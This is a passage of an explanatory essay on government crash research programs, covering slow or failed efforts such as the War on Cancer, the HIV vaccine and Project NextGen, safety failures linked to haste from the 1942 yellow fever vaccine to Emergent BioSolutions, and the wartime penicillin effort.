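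The experiment's records also include an estimate of what the imaginary country would have to spend. The largest expense was making plutonium, which required a reactor and processing plants that would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The country could afford to produce only one of the two possible bomb materials, so the physicists had to choose a design that used that material.

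## Well-funded programs that stayed slow

Most of the programs described so far met their goals, which is largely why people still study them. Governments have also put money and talent into efforts that took decades longer than their supporters hoped or never succeeded.

### Famous programs are a biased sample

Suppose a country starts 100 crash programs and 20 succeed. If historians remember 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they will remember 18 successes and 8 failures, and the success rate will appear to be 69% instead of 20%. Most of the remembered successes may have had large budgets, firm deadlines and strong leaders, but most of the forgotten failures may have had them too.

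D'Souza and Snyder compiled a list of large US government missions by asking an AI chatbot for important projects with a tangible goal and a deadline, then keeping those that had cost more than $1 billion in 2023 dollars. Seven of these projects aimed to develop new technology: the Manhattan Project, the Apollo Moon landings, the Space Shuttle, GPS, the Human Genome Project, Warp Speed and the Strategic Defense Initiative. Only the last, a plan for missile defenses in space, clearly failed to produce what it promised. It cost $63 billion, compared with $37 billion for the Manhattan Project. But the list may underrepresent failures, because a request for important projects will tend to bring up the ones that worked. D'Souza and Snyder acknowledge that it probably leaves out some programs, and the nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, isn't on it.

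The same bias affects which programs people want to repeat. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) found calls for a new Manhattan Project for AIDS, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. He suggests that people mention the "War on Cancer" less often as a model because it looks like a failure, since cancer still kills so many people.

Even Warp Speed could have failed. Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* (2022), by an economist who had argued for a larger program, says that Warp Speed's bets were smart but also lucky. In the model D’Souza and Snyder used to compare vaccine portfolios, a well-chosen set of six candidates had a 75% chance of at least one success, and all 20 leading candidates together had an 87% chance. If the model is right, a program of Warp Speed's size would have produced no successful vaccine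 about one time in four, and people might then have cited it as proof that money cannot speed up vaccine development.

### Cancer and missing knowledge

In January 1971 President Nixon called for an effort against cancer like the ones that had split the atom and reached the Moon. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that year, giving the National Cancer Institute more money and authority. Cancer still causes about 600,000 deaths a year in the United States. Wellerstein thinks it may be unfair to call the effort a failure, because doctors can now treat many cancers and researchers have learned a great deal about the disease. But it did not produce the general cure that the comparison with the Moon landing had implied it might.

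One reason is that cancer is many diseases. Robertson and Wu (2023), in *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, give curing cancer as an example of a goal too broad for a crash program, because different cancers pose different research problems. D'Souza and Snyder add that the necessary research may be so basic that each discovery has to build on earlier ones.

Parallel approaches help little in that situation. Suppose Scherer's ten approaches all depend on an understanding of the disease that researchers have only a 10% chance of already having. The chance of at least one success falls from 89% to about 9%, and adding more approaches cannot raise it above 10%.

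In the Second World War, a US commission developed the country's first licensed flu vaccine in less than two years. It could build on work since the 1930s on isolating, growing and purifying the virus. Crash programs of the 1940s against anthrax and other less familiar diseases failed. D'Souza and Snyder attribute the difference to how much scientists already knew, which is plausible because all of these programs had wartime urgency.

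The more recent Cancer Moonshot had a budget of $1.8 billion over seven years, or about $260 million a year. Warp Speed cost roughly 70 times that annual amount in about a year. D'Souza and Snyder defend the slower pace. They argue that a company that cures cancer would already earn a fortune and that researchers working in sequence can learn from each result. More money also does not guarantee speed. The federal government spent $3.8 billion on Alzheimer's research in 2023 alone, and that field may also need more basic research before a crash program would make sense.

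Better thinking might have helped more with cancer than with the other programs in this section, because a lack of knowledge held cancer researchers back. But they could get much of that knowledge only from experiments on cells, animals and patients, and they often needed years to find out whether a treatment helped people live longer.

### The HIV vaccine

Scientists identified the virus that causes AIDS in the early 1980s, and American officials hoped that a vaccine would soon follow. Four decades later, there is still no licensed HIV vaccine.

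HIV is a much harder vaccine target than the COVID-19 virus. Most people recover from COVID-19, so vaccine developers knew the immune system could clear the virus. The immune system almost never clears HIV, which left researchers with no natural recovery to imitate. HIV also mutates quickly and inserts its genes into the DNA of immune cells, where it can remain hidden for years.

Researchers also had no immune marker that reliably showed whether a vaccine would protect people, so they had to wait for infections. In a hypothetical trial with 10,000 participants, half are given a placebo, and 1% of the placebo group catches HIV each year. If the vaccine is 60% effective, there will be about 70 infections a year across both groups, and it will take just over two years to reach 150. If researchers need the result of one trial to design the next vaccine, five attempts will take more than ten years,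 even if designing each vaccine takes no time.

Companies developed HIV drugs unusually quickly, as Hanney and colleagues noted. The drug and vaccine efforts targeted the same disease under the same public pressure, so a lack of urgency cannot explain why the vaccine took longer. Drug researchers could test treatments on people who already had the virus, and eventually could see within weeks whether a drug was reducing the amount of virus in a patient's blood. Vaccine researchers had no such early measure. A better vaccine design could have saved them several rounds of trials, but they would still have needed years to confirm that it worked.

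The search for an HIV vaccine did help Warp Speed, because smaller companies in the program could use a trial network experienced in testing HIV vaccines, according to Zimmer, Mueller and Weiland (2023).

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

Soon after the Second World War, the US military began work on a bomber powered by a nuclear reactor, which could in principle have stayed in the air for days without refueling. The main difficulty was protecting the crew from radiation, because effective shielding was extremely heavy. In ground tests, engineers ran jet engines on heat from a reactor, and a modified bomber carried a working reactor in flight. But no aircraft flew on nuclear power, and President Kennedy canceled the program.

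By then the bomber had lost most of its purpose. Tankers could refuel ordinary bombers in the air, and the ballistic missiles developed under General Schriever could reach distant targets without a crew. D'Souza and Snyder point out that the product of a crash program often loses much of its value after a certain date, as a vaccine does when a pandemic ends. For the nuclear-powered bomber, that date came when long-range missiles entered service.

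More engineering work might have produced a flying prototype, but probably not one worth its cost. Better analysis could have helped by persuading the government to stop sooner. Engineers could estimate the weight of the shielding long before they had an aircraft, and officials could foresee that the missiles would be developed. It is less certain that officials would have acted on such an analysis, since canceling a large military program is also a political decision.

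### Project NextGen

In April 2023 the Biden administration launched Project NextGen, a $5 billion program to develop better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. The first vaccines protected well against severe illness but were less good at preventing infection, and their protection faded. The program's goal was to develop vaccines that protect for longer, reduce transmission and work against new variants. Several of the candidates were mucosal vaccines, which people inhale, swallow or spray into the nose to build immunity where the virus enters the body.

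Warp Speed had its first authorized vaccine seven months after the government announced the program. Project NextGen took 14 months to award its main vaccine contract to Vaxart, whose vaccine is a tablet (Vaxart, 2026). Vaxart's large trial started in September 2024, 17 months after NextGen launched, according to PLOS's *Another Intranasal Covid Vaccine Trial Starting in the US* (2026).

Vaxart's vaccine was at least as far along as the 2020 candidates had been. Moderna had been testing its vaccine in people for only two months when the government announced Warp Speed, whereas Vaxart had begun its first human trial in 2020 and a second in 2021. The change of administration in January 2025 also cannot explain the first 17 months, because the government that launched NextGen was still in office.

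NextGen planned six Phase IIb trials, medium-sized studies that would give a first indication of efficacy. Only two are known to have gone ahead.

| Company | Vaccine | What happened to the planned trial |
|---|---|---|
| Vaxart | Tablet | Enrolled about 5,400 of 10,000 people, main results due in 2027 |
| CyanVac | Nasal | Began in December 2024, fully recruited by November 2025 |
| Castlevax | Nasal | Grant paused, company began a much smaller trial |
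| Codagenix | Nasal | Apparently never started |
| GeoVax | Injected, for people with weak immune systems | Government ended the funding in April 2025 |
| Gritstone | Injected, using RNA that copies itself | Company went bankrupt |

#### The cancellations of 2025

The Trump administration began ending NextGen awards within months of taking office. GeoVax lost its funding on 11 April 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS abruptly terminates funding for Atlanta biotech’s next-gen vaccine study*. The Codagenix award, worth up to $389 million, also appears to have ended that year (GHTC, 2026). By August the administration was phasing out NextGen's trials more generally, according to Roll Call's *HHS phases out mRNA vaccine trials for COVID-19, bird flu* (2025).

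The health department also moved $500 million from NextGen to a single flu vaccine project that had been through only a small safety study. CBS News' *HHS redirects $500 million to Trump appointee's vaccine project, bypassing reviews* reports that the transfer avoided the usual assessment by career scientists. A department spokesperson called NextGen wasteful and said it had neglected other pandemic threats. The spokesperson said NextGen had spent $1.63 billion on vaccines and $1.19 billion on treatments.

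On 5 August 2025, Vaxart learned that it would have to stop work on its trial, even though the trial's safety board had allowed it to continue unchanged (PharmTech's *BARDA Pulls Plug on Vaxart Oral COVID Vaccine Trial After mRNA Rollback* (2025)). The company could still follow the people who had already taken part. In November it expected results in late 2026 (Vaxart, 2025). By August 2026 the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027, about four years after NextGen began. The government released more money for the trial in June 2026, bringing the authorized total to $344.8 million.

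#### A harder goal to measure

NextGen's vaccines had to do more than the first ones because the program took on some of the problems that Warp Speed had left for later. D'Souza and Snyder note that Warp Speed chose not to pursue vaccines that would resist new variants. They think this was probably sensible, because a more ambitious target could have delayed the first doses. Diamond, in *Don't call it Operation Warp Speed 2*, called the science behind NextGen's vaccines "largely unproven".

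Good vaccines also made better ones harder to test. Moderna compared its vaccine with a placebo in 2020, but Vaxart is comparing its tablet with an approved mRNA vaccine. Suppose the tablet leads to 30% fewer cases than the mRNA vaccine. In a trial with equal arms, about 41% of cases would be in the tablet arm, not far below the 50% expected if the two vaccines were equally good. The trial would need about 330 cases to have a 90% chance of showing that the tablet was better, while Moderna's vaccine could have passed its first analysis with 53 cases.

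Cutting the trial short saved the government money but made the trial more likely to miss a real improvement. If 10,000 participants would have produced 330 cases, 5,400 would produce about 180, and the chance of detecting the tablet's advantage would fall from 90% to about two thirds.

Longer-lasting protection also takes time to demonstrate. Observing 12 months of protection takes at least 12 months, though an immune marker might predict it sooner. Human challenge trials may shorten the test of whether mucosal vaccines prevent infection. According to PLOS, an international consortium called MUSICC is working on such trials.

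#### Money, trial sites and urgency

A harder goal does not explain why NextGen took so long to start its trials. Zimmer and colleagues reported in June 2023 that NextGen had neither Warp Speed's money nor a mandate to buy vaccines in bulk. Companies therefore could not count on a large government order if they succeeded. In an earlier draft, D'Souza and Snyder contrasted NextGen's conventional awards with Warp Speed's support from development to delivery, and warned that NextGen's broad aims and limited resources could make it lose focus.

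NextGen also gave up the trial network that had helped in 2020. Lawrence Corey, who directed the network, pointed out in June 2023 that companies would have to pay private firms to run their trials. An expert had therefore identified the problem a year before Vaxart's contract, and the officials running NextGen needed to decide whether to change the plan.

The program had no director when the government announced it, and several senior health officials had left or were about to leave. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, COVID-19 deaths were at their lowest level and much of the country had moved on from the pandemic. Ashish Jha, the White House COVID-19 response coordinator, said of the program, "It's a different time. We have a different set of goals."

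Some of the slowness was therefore reasonable. If a few months' delay causes fewer deaths than it did in 2020, a government has less reason to spend heavily on several vaccines at once or to build factories before it has trial results. But a slower program needs steady support for longer, and NextGen lost that support while its trials were under way.

One of NextGen's vaccines shows how little of the delay came from design. Washington University in St. Louis had developed a nasal vaccine, and India authorized a version of it in September 2022, before NextGen existed. A US trial of 80 people, which followed a NextGen grant, did not appear in the trial register until April 2026. The trial was fully recruited by the end of November, according to *A Drug Aimed at Vaccine Territory & Other NextGen Covid Vax News* (Bastian, 2026). India's authorization does not show that the vaccine would meet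 American standards, and none of the five mucosal vaccines in use has approval from a regulator that WHO classes as stringent. But the vaccine did not need another three and a half years of design before a small American safety trial.

More or better thinking might have helped NextGen find an immune marker for protection in the nose and throat, or choose stronger candidates, but it could hardly have prevented the cancellations or made up for the lack of a large purchase order.

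### Proposed conditions for success

In a draft paper, D'Souza and Snyder proposed three tests for whether a problem deserves a program like Warp Speed. The problem should be large in scale, its harm should grow quickly enough that speed matters, and a solution should have spillovers, meaning benefits to people other than the buyer. For example, a vaccine that reduces transmission also protects people who have not received it. Robertson and Wu instead ask whether most of the people involved agree on an urgent and specific goal, and whether the fundamental research already exists. The table applies the three tests and Robertson and Wu's research condition to the four programs.

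| Program | Scale | Speed matters | Spillovers | Research ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer after 1971 | Yes | Less than in a pandemic | Limited | No |
| HIV vaccine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Yes | Until missiles could do the job | Yes | Partly |
| Project NextGen | Yes | Less than in 2020 | Yes | Partly |

An HIV vaccine meets all three of D'Souza and Snyder's original tests, yet decades of research have not produced one. The tests identify problems where a quick solution would be worth a great deal of public money, but they do not show whether money can produce that solution. The published version of the paper has five conditions, including a well-defined technological goal based on fairly well-established science. It also warns that crash programs can bring together and apply new science but "rarely generate it".

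Readiness is a better guide to success, but it is hard to judge in advance. Robertson and Wu suggest using technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 for basic research to 9 for technology in regular use. They set a minimum of 5, meaning the technology has worked in a laboratory as part of a system that is at least partly integrated. D'Souza and Snyder put mRNA vaccines at about 6 or 7 just before the pandemic, although some experts at the time gave them almost no chance of success.

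By this standard, Groves should not have ordered the plutonium plant before the first chain reaction. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* argues that physicists had worked out the essential theory of fission by that summer and most of what remained was engineering. That is largely true of the factories, but nobody yet knew how to make a plutonium bomb work. A strict readiness rule would have prevented some hopeless programs, but it would also have delayed one of the most famous successes.

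Readiness also explains only part of what happened to NextGen. Its lead vaccine had already been through two human trials, but the program lacked broad agreement that its goal was urgent, another condition Robertson and Wu set. *Marginal Revolution* lists existing motivation among its conditions, alongside known science, relaxed regulation and large benefits to society. Many people at Pfizer and Moderna in 2020 felt they were doing the most important work of their lives, and a government cannot easily create that feeling with a grant.

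Such motivation eventually fades, even when a program succeeds. Irvin Stewart, the deputy director of the OSRD, recalled that nothing could hold the group together once the war ended. Slaoui left Warp Speed in February 2021, and D'Souza and Snyder say that the program soon became a more ordinary bureaucracy and struggled to organize work on vaccines for new variants.

### The objection to new Manhattan Projects

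Wellerstein objects to new Manhattan Projects because the original depended on conditions a democracy should not want to repeat. The government kept the bomb secret from almost all of Congress. In December 1942 Bush estimated that it would cost $400 million, and it ended up costing about five times as much. The purpose changed from deterring a German bomb to attacking Japan, and fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy. Wellerstein would accept another such project only against a threat as grave as a Nazi atomic bomb had seemed.

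The same secrecy protected the Manhattan Project from cancellation. Members of Congress who asked about its costs got no answer, though a few eventually learned enough to approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet. If the project had been debated openly in the summer of 1944, when neither enrichment plant was producing what it needed and the plutonium bomb design had just failed, opponents would have had a strong case for stopping it. Project NextGen worked in public, and a new government could end its contracts. Voters may prefer such public control, but it means that a program that needs four years to get its main results must survive at least one presidential election.

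## Safety failures caused by haste

Haste contributed to safety failures in several programs, though some of the harm would probably have happened without it. American soldiers caught hepatitis from a wartime vaccine, and children caught polio from a vaccine that the government had licensed within hours. A factory in Baltimore ruined hundreds of millions of COVID-19 vaccine doses, and plutonium plants in the Soviet Union and Britain released radioactive material.

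### The army's yellow fever vaccine

In 1940 the US Army was preparing to send troops to the tropics, where they might catch yellow fever. It asked for vaccine from the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity whose New York laboratory had developed one. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the armed forces decided to vaccinate all troops because they might have to be moved quickly between continents. The laboratory's monthly shipments rose from 57,000 doses in January 1941 to 1.3 million in March 1942, according to the official investigation, *Jaundice in Army Personnel in the Western Region of the United States* (Sawyer, Meyer and colleagues, 1944).

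The vaccine contained live, weakened virus, which soon died in plain salt water, so the laboratory preserved it in human blood serum. Some of the donors carried hepatitis B, a virus that nobody had yet identified. One donor had developed jaundice, a sign of liver disease, the year before. The investigators estimated that this donor's serum could have gone into 250,000 doses.

Thomas, Lorenzetti and Spragins (2013) report in *Mortality and Morbidity Among Military Personnel and Civilians During the 1930s* that Brazil was already using a vaccine without serum and that the Rockefeller Foundation knew about it. But nobody had fully tested that vaccine in the field, so the foundation's scientists kept the serum instead of waiting for such a test.

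Jaundice appeared 60 to 150 days after vaccination. The laboratory shipped 7.7 million doses, nearly half of them in the 100 days before it stopped production on 10 April 1942. The army therefore vaccinated very large numbers of soldiers before it could see the effects of earlier injections.

US military hospitals admitted 49,233 hepatitis patients in 1942, nearly all of them because of the yellow fever vaccine, and 84 died. The average stay was 49 days, so the armed forces lost about 6,600 person-years of service. Another 280,000 people probably had unrecognized infections, according to *Medical Virology of Hepatitis B*. Nine of the army's 117 vaccine batches accounted for 88% of the cases that Sawyer and colleagues could trace to a batch. Among recipients of 70 other batches, jaundice was no more common than was normal in the army, so those cases would probably have occurred anyway.

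Keeping the serum saved little or no time. The laboratory removed it in April 1942 and supplied more than four million doses of the serum-free vaccine by the end of the year, with no further reports of hepatitis among American troops. There was probably also time for a field test, which would have needed about five months of observation after the last injection. The military first requested vaccine 18 months before Pearl Harbor.

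Historians disagree about whether the scientists should have known better. Thomas and colleagues think a thorough search of the medical literature would have prevented the outbreak, since doctors had described jaundice after vaccination as early as 1885. *The 1942 Massive Contamination of Yellow Fever Vaccine* blames arrogance. Scientists in Rio de Janeiro had traced their own contamination to serum in 1940 and stopped using it, but could not persuade their American colleagues to do the same. In JPHMP Direct's *Mischaracterization of a Misadventure = Misinformation*, John Marr and John Cathey reply that nobody rushed the vaccine. It had received a license in 1938 after extensive use in Brazil, and they call the American decision prudent given what experts knew.

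The evidence was less clear in 1941 than it looks now. After outbreaks in Britain and Brazil, investigators had mainly suspected that the stock of yellow fever virus was contaminated. The New York laboratory therefore chose a stock that had caused no trouble in 600,000 Colombians, and it heated the serum. In 1941, Brazil's first serum-free vaccine caused cases of brain inflammation, which investigators later traced to a different strain of the virus. Still, a British researcher had written in 1940 that serum seemed to be the only possible source of the jaundice. Wilbur Sawyer and Johannes Bauer, who had made the decision, also co-wrote the official investigation, so its account of the decision is not independent.

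The British and Brazilian outbreaks happened without military demand for the vaccine, so the contamination had causes besides haste. But the war greatly increased the number of people who received the vaccine before anyone had tested the alternative.

### The Cutter polio vaccine

On 12 April 1955, researchers at the University of Michigan announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked. The US government licensed it within hours, according to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*. Parents were frightened of polio. It usually spread most in summer, so a delay of even a few months could have left many children unprotected for another season.

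Manufacturers made Salk's vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde, but some batches from Cutter Laboratories still contained live virus. About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine in ten days, and about 120,000 of the doses were contaminated, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The virus also spread to the families and neighbors of vaccinated children. It severely paralyzed 164 people and killed ten. *Vaccine Hesitancy* also reports ten deaths but says 200 people were permanently disabled.

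Idaho typically recorded 11 polio cases between April and June in earlier years. In the same months of 1955 it recorded 88, and investigators attributed 84 of them to the vaccine.

The contaminated batches had passed the required safety tests. Inspectors can test only part of a batch, so they can easily miss a small amount of live virus. If a 100-liter batch contains one live virus particle per liter and inspectors test half a liter, they will find nothing 61% of the time. Yet about 100 of the batch's 100,000 one-milliliter doses will contain live virus.

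Repeated tests are much harder to pass by luck. If every batch is as bad as the one in the example, the chance that ten in a row will pass is less than 1%. Before the 1954 field trial, manufacturers had to show that they could make consecutive batches without live virus. The government dropped this requirement when it licensed the vaccine. As a result, officials could learn little from the trial's good safety record about what the companies would produce in 1955.

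In a review of Paul Offit's history *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor (2006) stresses that the outbreak had several causes, including a virus-killing process that manufacturers did not fully understand. A few cases also followed vaccine made by another company, Wyeth. Slower licensing might therefore not have prevented every case, but a company required to produce a run of clean batches would have had a better chance of finding the problem.

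Cutter withdrew its vaccine on 27 April, 15 days after the license. In May the government suspended all polio vaccination while it checked the other manufacturers. The quick license still saved time by letting many children receive good vaccine before the summer, though the suspension offset some of that gain.

### Cross-contamination in Baltimore

Operation Warp Speed began at-risk manufacturing at the Baltimore plant of its contractor Emergent BioSolutions before the plant was ready. Emergent made the active ingredients of both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines there, and in 2021 the company was short of trained quality-control staff.

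Federal officials knew early about problems at Emergent BioSolutions' vaccine plant. According to *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, in April 2020 inspectors reported poor training and weak protection against contamination. The government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract the next month. In June the FDA said the plant was not ready for commercial production, but Emergent started making AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July, before it had fixed all the problems.

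In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson, Janssen's parent company, found that a batch of its vaccine made by Emergent contained material from AstraZeneca's vaccine. The government ended AstraZeneca production at Emergent's plant in April and paused Janssen production there for almost four months. None of the vaccine that Emergent made after the restart was usable, according to the subcommittee's update, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

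| What happened to Emergent's vaccine | Doses |
|---|---|
| Released by the FDA, all made before the pause | 180 million |
| Made before the pause and destroyed | 240 million |
| Made before the pause and expired in quarantine | 60 million |
| Made after the restart and rejected | 225 million |

About three quarters of the output was therefore wasted. The total includes batches that workers stopped partway through, so many doses never reached a vial. KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds* notes that Emergent disputed an earlier, lower estimate of about 400 million. The subcommittee's Democratic staff had a political reason to criticize a contract the Trump administration had awarded, though they based their figures on information from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson.

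No contaminated doses reached the public, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Batch testing had kept a manufacturing failure at Emergent from becoming another Cutter incident, but this protection depended on honest records. In February 2021, Emergent employees removed warning tags from two containers of vaccine about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, then put the tags back that evening. The government paid Emergent $330 million before ending the contract, and some people abroad presumably waited longer for a vaccine.

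Haste better explains why the government relied on an unready plant than why the plant was in poor condition. One executive wrote in 2020 that he had been warning colleagues about the plant's quality systems "for a few years". The failures also continued after the pause, although Emergent had had months to correct them. A few more months of preparation in 2020 would have reduced the waste only if the company had used them better than it used the pause. All 180 million usable doses came from the period before the pause, so starting early did produce vaccine sooner, but it also meant discarding more than 180 million other doses.

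### Mayak and Windscale

The Soviet Union built Mayak, its plutonium plant in the Urals, in great haste and secrecy. From 1949 to 1956 the plant discharged about 76 million cubic meters of radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied water to villages downstream. Discharging waste into the river let the managers start production without first building enough treatment and storage. Nobody knows how many months this took off the schedule for the first Soviet bomb.

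On 29 September 1957 a tank of highly radioactive waste exploded at Mayak after its cooling system failed. The explosion contaminated an area with at least 270,000 inhabitants, and the authorities evacuated 10,000 to 12,000 people. By some accounts 200 or more people died of radiation sickness, but doctors diagnosed only 66 cases of its chronic form, and the long-term death toll is unknown.

The hurry to build the first bomb explains the early dumping in the river better than it explains the explosion. By 1957 the Soviet Union had had the bomb for eight years, long enough to store the waste more safely. Continued pressure to produce plutonium probably played a part, but so did secrecy and poor maintenance.

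Britain started its two plutonium reactors at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, in October 1950 and June 1951. When neutrons displace atoms in a reactor's graphite, the graphite stores energy that can later escape as heat. Operators at Windscale released this energy from time to time by warming the graphite, a procedure the designers had not planned for. By 1957 the government also wanted material for a hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could stop testing. Engineers had trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel containers to increase production, which reduced the safety margin.

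Operators discovered a fire in the first reactor on 10 October 1957, after one of these heatings. Both reactors closed permanently. In 1988 the British government estimated that the fire would eventually cause about 100 cancer deaths, but later studies of the population have not found such an increase.

The government's published account blamed errors of judgment by the staff, while later historians have put more weight on the design and the demands for production. A slower program would still have had to release the energy stored in the graphite, but it would have had more time to study the graphite and install better instruments, and less reason to reduce the cooling.

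Filters at the top of Windscale's chimneys caught some of the radioactive dust. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them when the chimneys were already partly built, and critics called them his folly. Like the extra fuel channels at Hanford, the filters were added late, and some people thought them unnecessary until the reactor failed.

### Rare side effects of the COVID-19 vaccines

The developers of the COVID-19 vaccines kept the full-size efficacy trials, with about 15,000 vaccinated people in a trial of 30,000. A few serious side effects emerged only after millions of people had received the vaccines. Even a trial that large cannot reliably detect reactions that affect a few people in a million, so haste was not the main reason these side effects were found late.

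If a reaction affects a share *p* of vaccinated people, the chance that none of *n* people will have it is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*np*</sup>.

If a vaccine causes a side effect at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Researchers who see no cases can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Seeing no cases among 15,000 people is still consistent with a rate of up to one in 5,000, which would mean 20,000 cases in a country that vaccinated 100 million people.

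The table shows how many vaccinated people a trial would need for a 95% chance of including at least one case, calculated with the same rule from approximate rates in US safety monitoring.

| Side effect | Approximate rate | Vaccinations needed to expect at least one case with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heart inflammation (myocarditis) in males aged 16 and 17 after a second Pfizer-BioNTech dose | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 in this group |
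| Severe allergic reaction to an mRNA vaccine | 5 per million doses | 600,000 |
| Blood clots with low platelets after the Janssen vaccine | 4 per million doses | 750,000 |

A trial would have needed 1.5 million participants, half of them given a placebo, to detect the blood clots. That is 50 times as many as in Moderna's trial. A longer trial would have helped little, because severe allergic reactions usually begin within minutes, heart inflammation within days and the clots within about three weeks, all well within the FDA's two-month follow-up. Trials of the same size run in the ordinary sequence would probably have missed these side effects too.

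The speed of the vaccination campaign affected how many people received a vaccine before doctors noticed a problem. US officials paused the Janssen vaccine on 13 April 2021, 45 days after its authorization, after six reports of a rare type of blood clot among nearly seven million doses. A slower campaign would have exposed fewer people by that date, but it would also have taken longer to reveal the problem and left more people unprotected against COVID-19.

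### Financial risk and safety risk

A shortcut risks only money if the program can still discard a bad product before anyone uses it. Building factories early, buying doses of several candidates and making vaccine during the trials met this condition, as long as regulators waited for the trial results and tested each batch. Removing the last check before people are exposed puts them at risk, as happened when the Rockefeller Foundation used serum without testing the alternative, the US government dropped the requirement for consecutive clean batches, and Mayak's managers released waste into a river that people used.

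Emergent's early start put patients as well as money at risk, because contaminated vaccine could have passed inspection. Spending on trained staff, separate production rooms and independent testing would have reduced the danger to patients. A program that can pay for such protection has little excuse for accepting more safety risk to save money.

Some safety checks can go faster with more money or people, while others take a fixed time.

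| Safety check | What determines how long it takes |
|---|---|
| Searching earlier reports and donors' medical histories | Number and skill of the people doing it |
| Training staff, cleaning a plant and separating products | Labor, equipment and management |
| Growing bacteria from vaccine samples | Growth of the bacteria, with seven days of observation in 1942 |
| Watching animals injected with the vaccine | The animals' response, with 30 days for monkeys in 1942 |
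| Watching the first recipients for delayed illness | Course of the illness, such as 4–10 days for paralysis after Cutter's vaccine |
| Looking for very rare side effects | Number of people vaccinated, then the time the reaction takes to appear |

A fixed observation period protects people only against harms that can be detected during it. The Rockefeller laboratory watched its monkeys for a month, but they showed no sign of hepatitis because scientists at the time could not infect animals with it. Even a two-month follow-up like the FDA's in 2020 would have missed most of the soldiers' jaundice, which in one hospital appeared after an average of 100 days.

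Programs can limit the harm done before side effects appear by vaccinating a small group first and pausing before they vaccinate everyone else. If Cutter's vaccine had first gone to 40,000 people instead of 400,000, and contaminated doses had been equally common among them, officials could have expected about 16 cases of paralysis instead of 164. Most cases among the first recipients would have appeared within a two-week pause. The same precaution with the yellow fever vaccine would have taken about five months, so the army would have had to start vaccinating well before it needed to send troops abroad.

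## What adding scientists and engineers bought

Most crash programs hired large numbers of scientists and engineers. Extra people save time only if they can work in parallel instead of waiting for the same missing result. The wartime penicillin program illustrates the difference. It put many researchers to work on two methods of making the drug, and only one method succeeded.

### A thousand chemists and a moldy cantaloupe

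Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, and a team at Oxford later purified the substance responsible, penicillin. Its first patient, a policeman with a severe infection, began to recover in February 1941 but died when the supply ran out. That summer Howard Florey and Norman Heatley of the Oxford team went to the United States to find someone who could make more. The OSRD's medical committee backed both growing the mold on a large scale and synthesizing the drug from simpler chemicals.

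John Sheehan, a chemist who worked on penicillin at the drug company Merck during the war, estimated that at least 1,000 chemists worked on synthesizing penicillin, according to Swann (1983) in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*. Mailer and Mason, in *Penicillin*, count 39 laboratories.

Some scientists had promised results within months. In January 1944 Merck reported that it had synthesized a trace of penicillin, and an Oxford group did the same two months later with a slightly different starting material. But a team at Cornell didn't isolate the synthetic product and prove what it was until 1946. By then the OSRD had closed the program, because the mold was supplying all the penicillin anyone needed.

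The chemists' main handicap was that they did not know the structure of penicillin. Researchers established it only in 1945, with the help of X-ray studies by Dorothy Hodgkin at Oxford. The molecule contains a ring of four atoms that breaks very easily. Until 1945, a chemist planning a synthesis had to guess at the end product, and a wrong guess could waste the work of everyone who shared it. Gross and Sampat also mention that the British and American teams shared information poorly and that penicillin for tests was scarce.

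The researchers working on the mold could make progress without knowing the structure. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Andrew Moyer found that adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of starch making, increased the yield tenfold. His colleagues wanted a mold that would grow throughout a deep tank instead of only on the surface of a liquid. The army collected several thousand samples for them from around the world, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *The Enduring Mystery of “Moldy Mary”*. The best strain came from a cantaloupe sold in Peoria, and two other laboratories improved it with X-rays and ultraviolet light.

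US penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. At about a million units per patient, that was enough to treat 21,000 people in 1943 and nearly seven million in 1945.

Extra people helped with the mold because the work was easy to divide. One technician could test a sample without waiting for another's result, and a better strain increased the output of every tank. The engineering could also be divided. Squibb found an additive that stopped the tanks from foaming, while Pfizer, which had made citric acid by fermentation since the 1920s, opened the first large deep-tank plant in March 1944. Twenty-one companies eventually took part in the fermentation work, so its success was not simply a small team's victory over a large one.

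Sheehan returned to the synthesis in 1948, after moving to MIT, and his group succeeded in 1957. Corey and Roberts (1995), in *John Clark Sheehan*, write that no other leading chemist then saw any reason to attempt it. Ten people working for nine years would have put in 90 person-years, while a thousand chemists would have put in 1,500 in 18 months. The comparison favors Sheehan because he knew the structure from the start and could read a 1,094-page record of what the wartime chemists had tried. But he had to invent gentler ways of joining molecules, because the known methods would have destroyed the ring. More chemists in 1944 might have found the gentler methods sooner, but only if some of them had stopped trying variations on the old ones.

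A large staff is not always necessary. In 1941 Sheehan and his former supervisor, Werner Bachmann, worked out a process for making the explosive RDX, and Sheehan finished his part by October. American factories used the process for the rest of the war.

### Training and coordination

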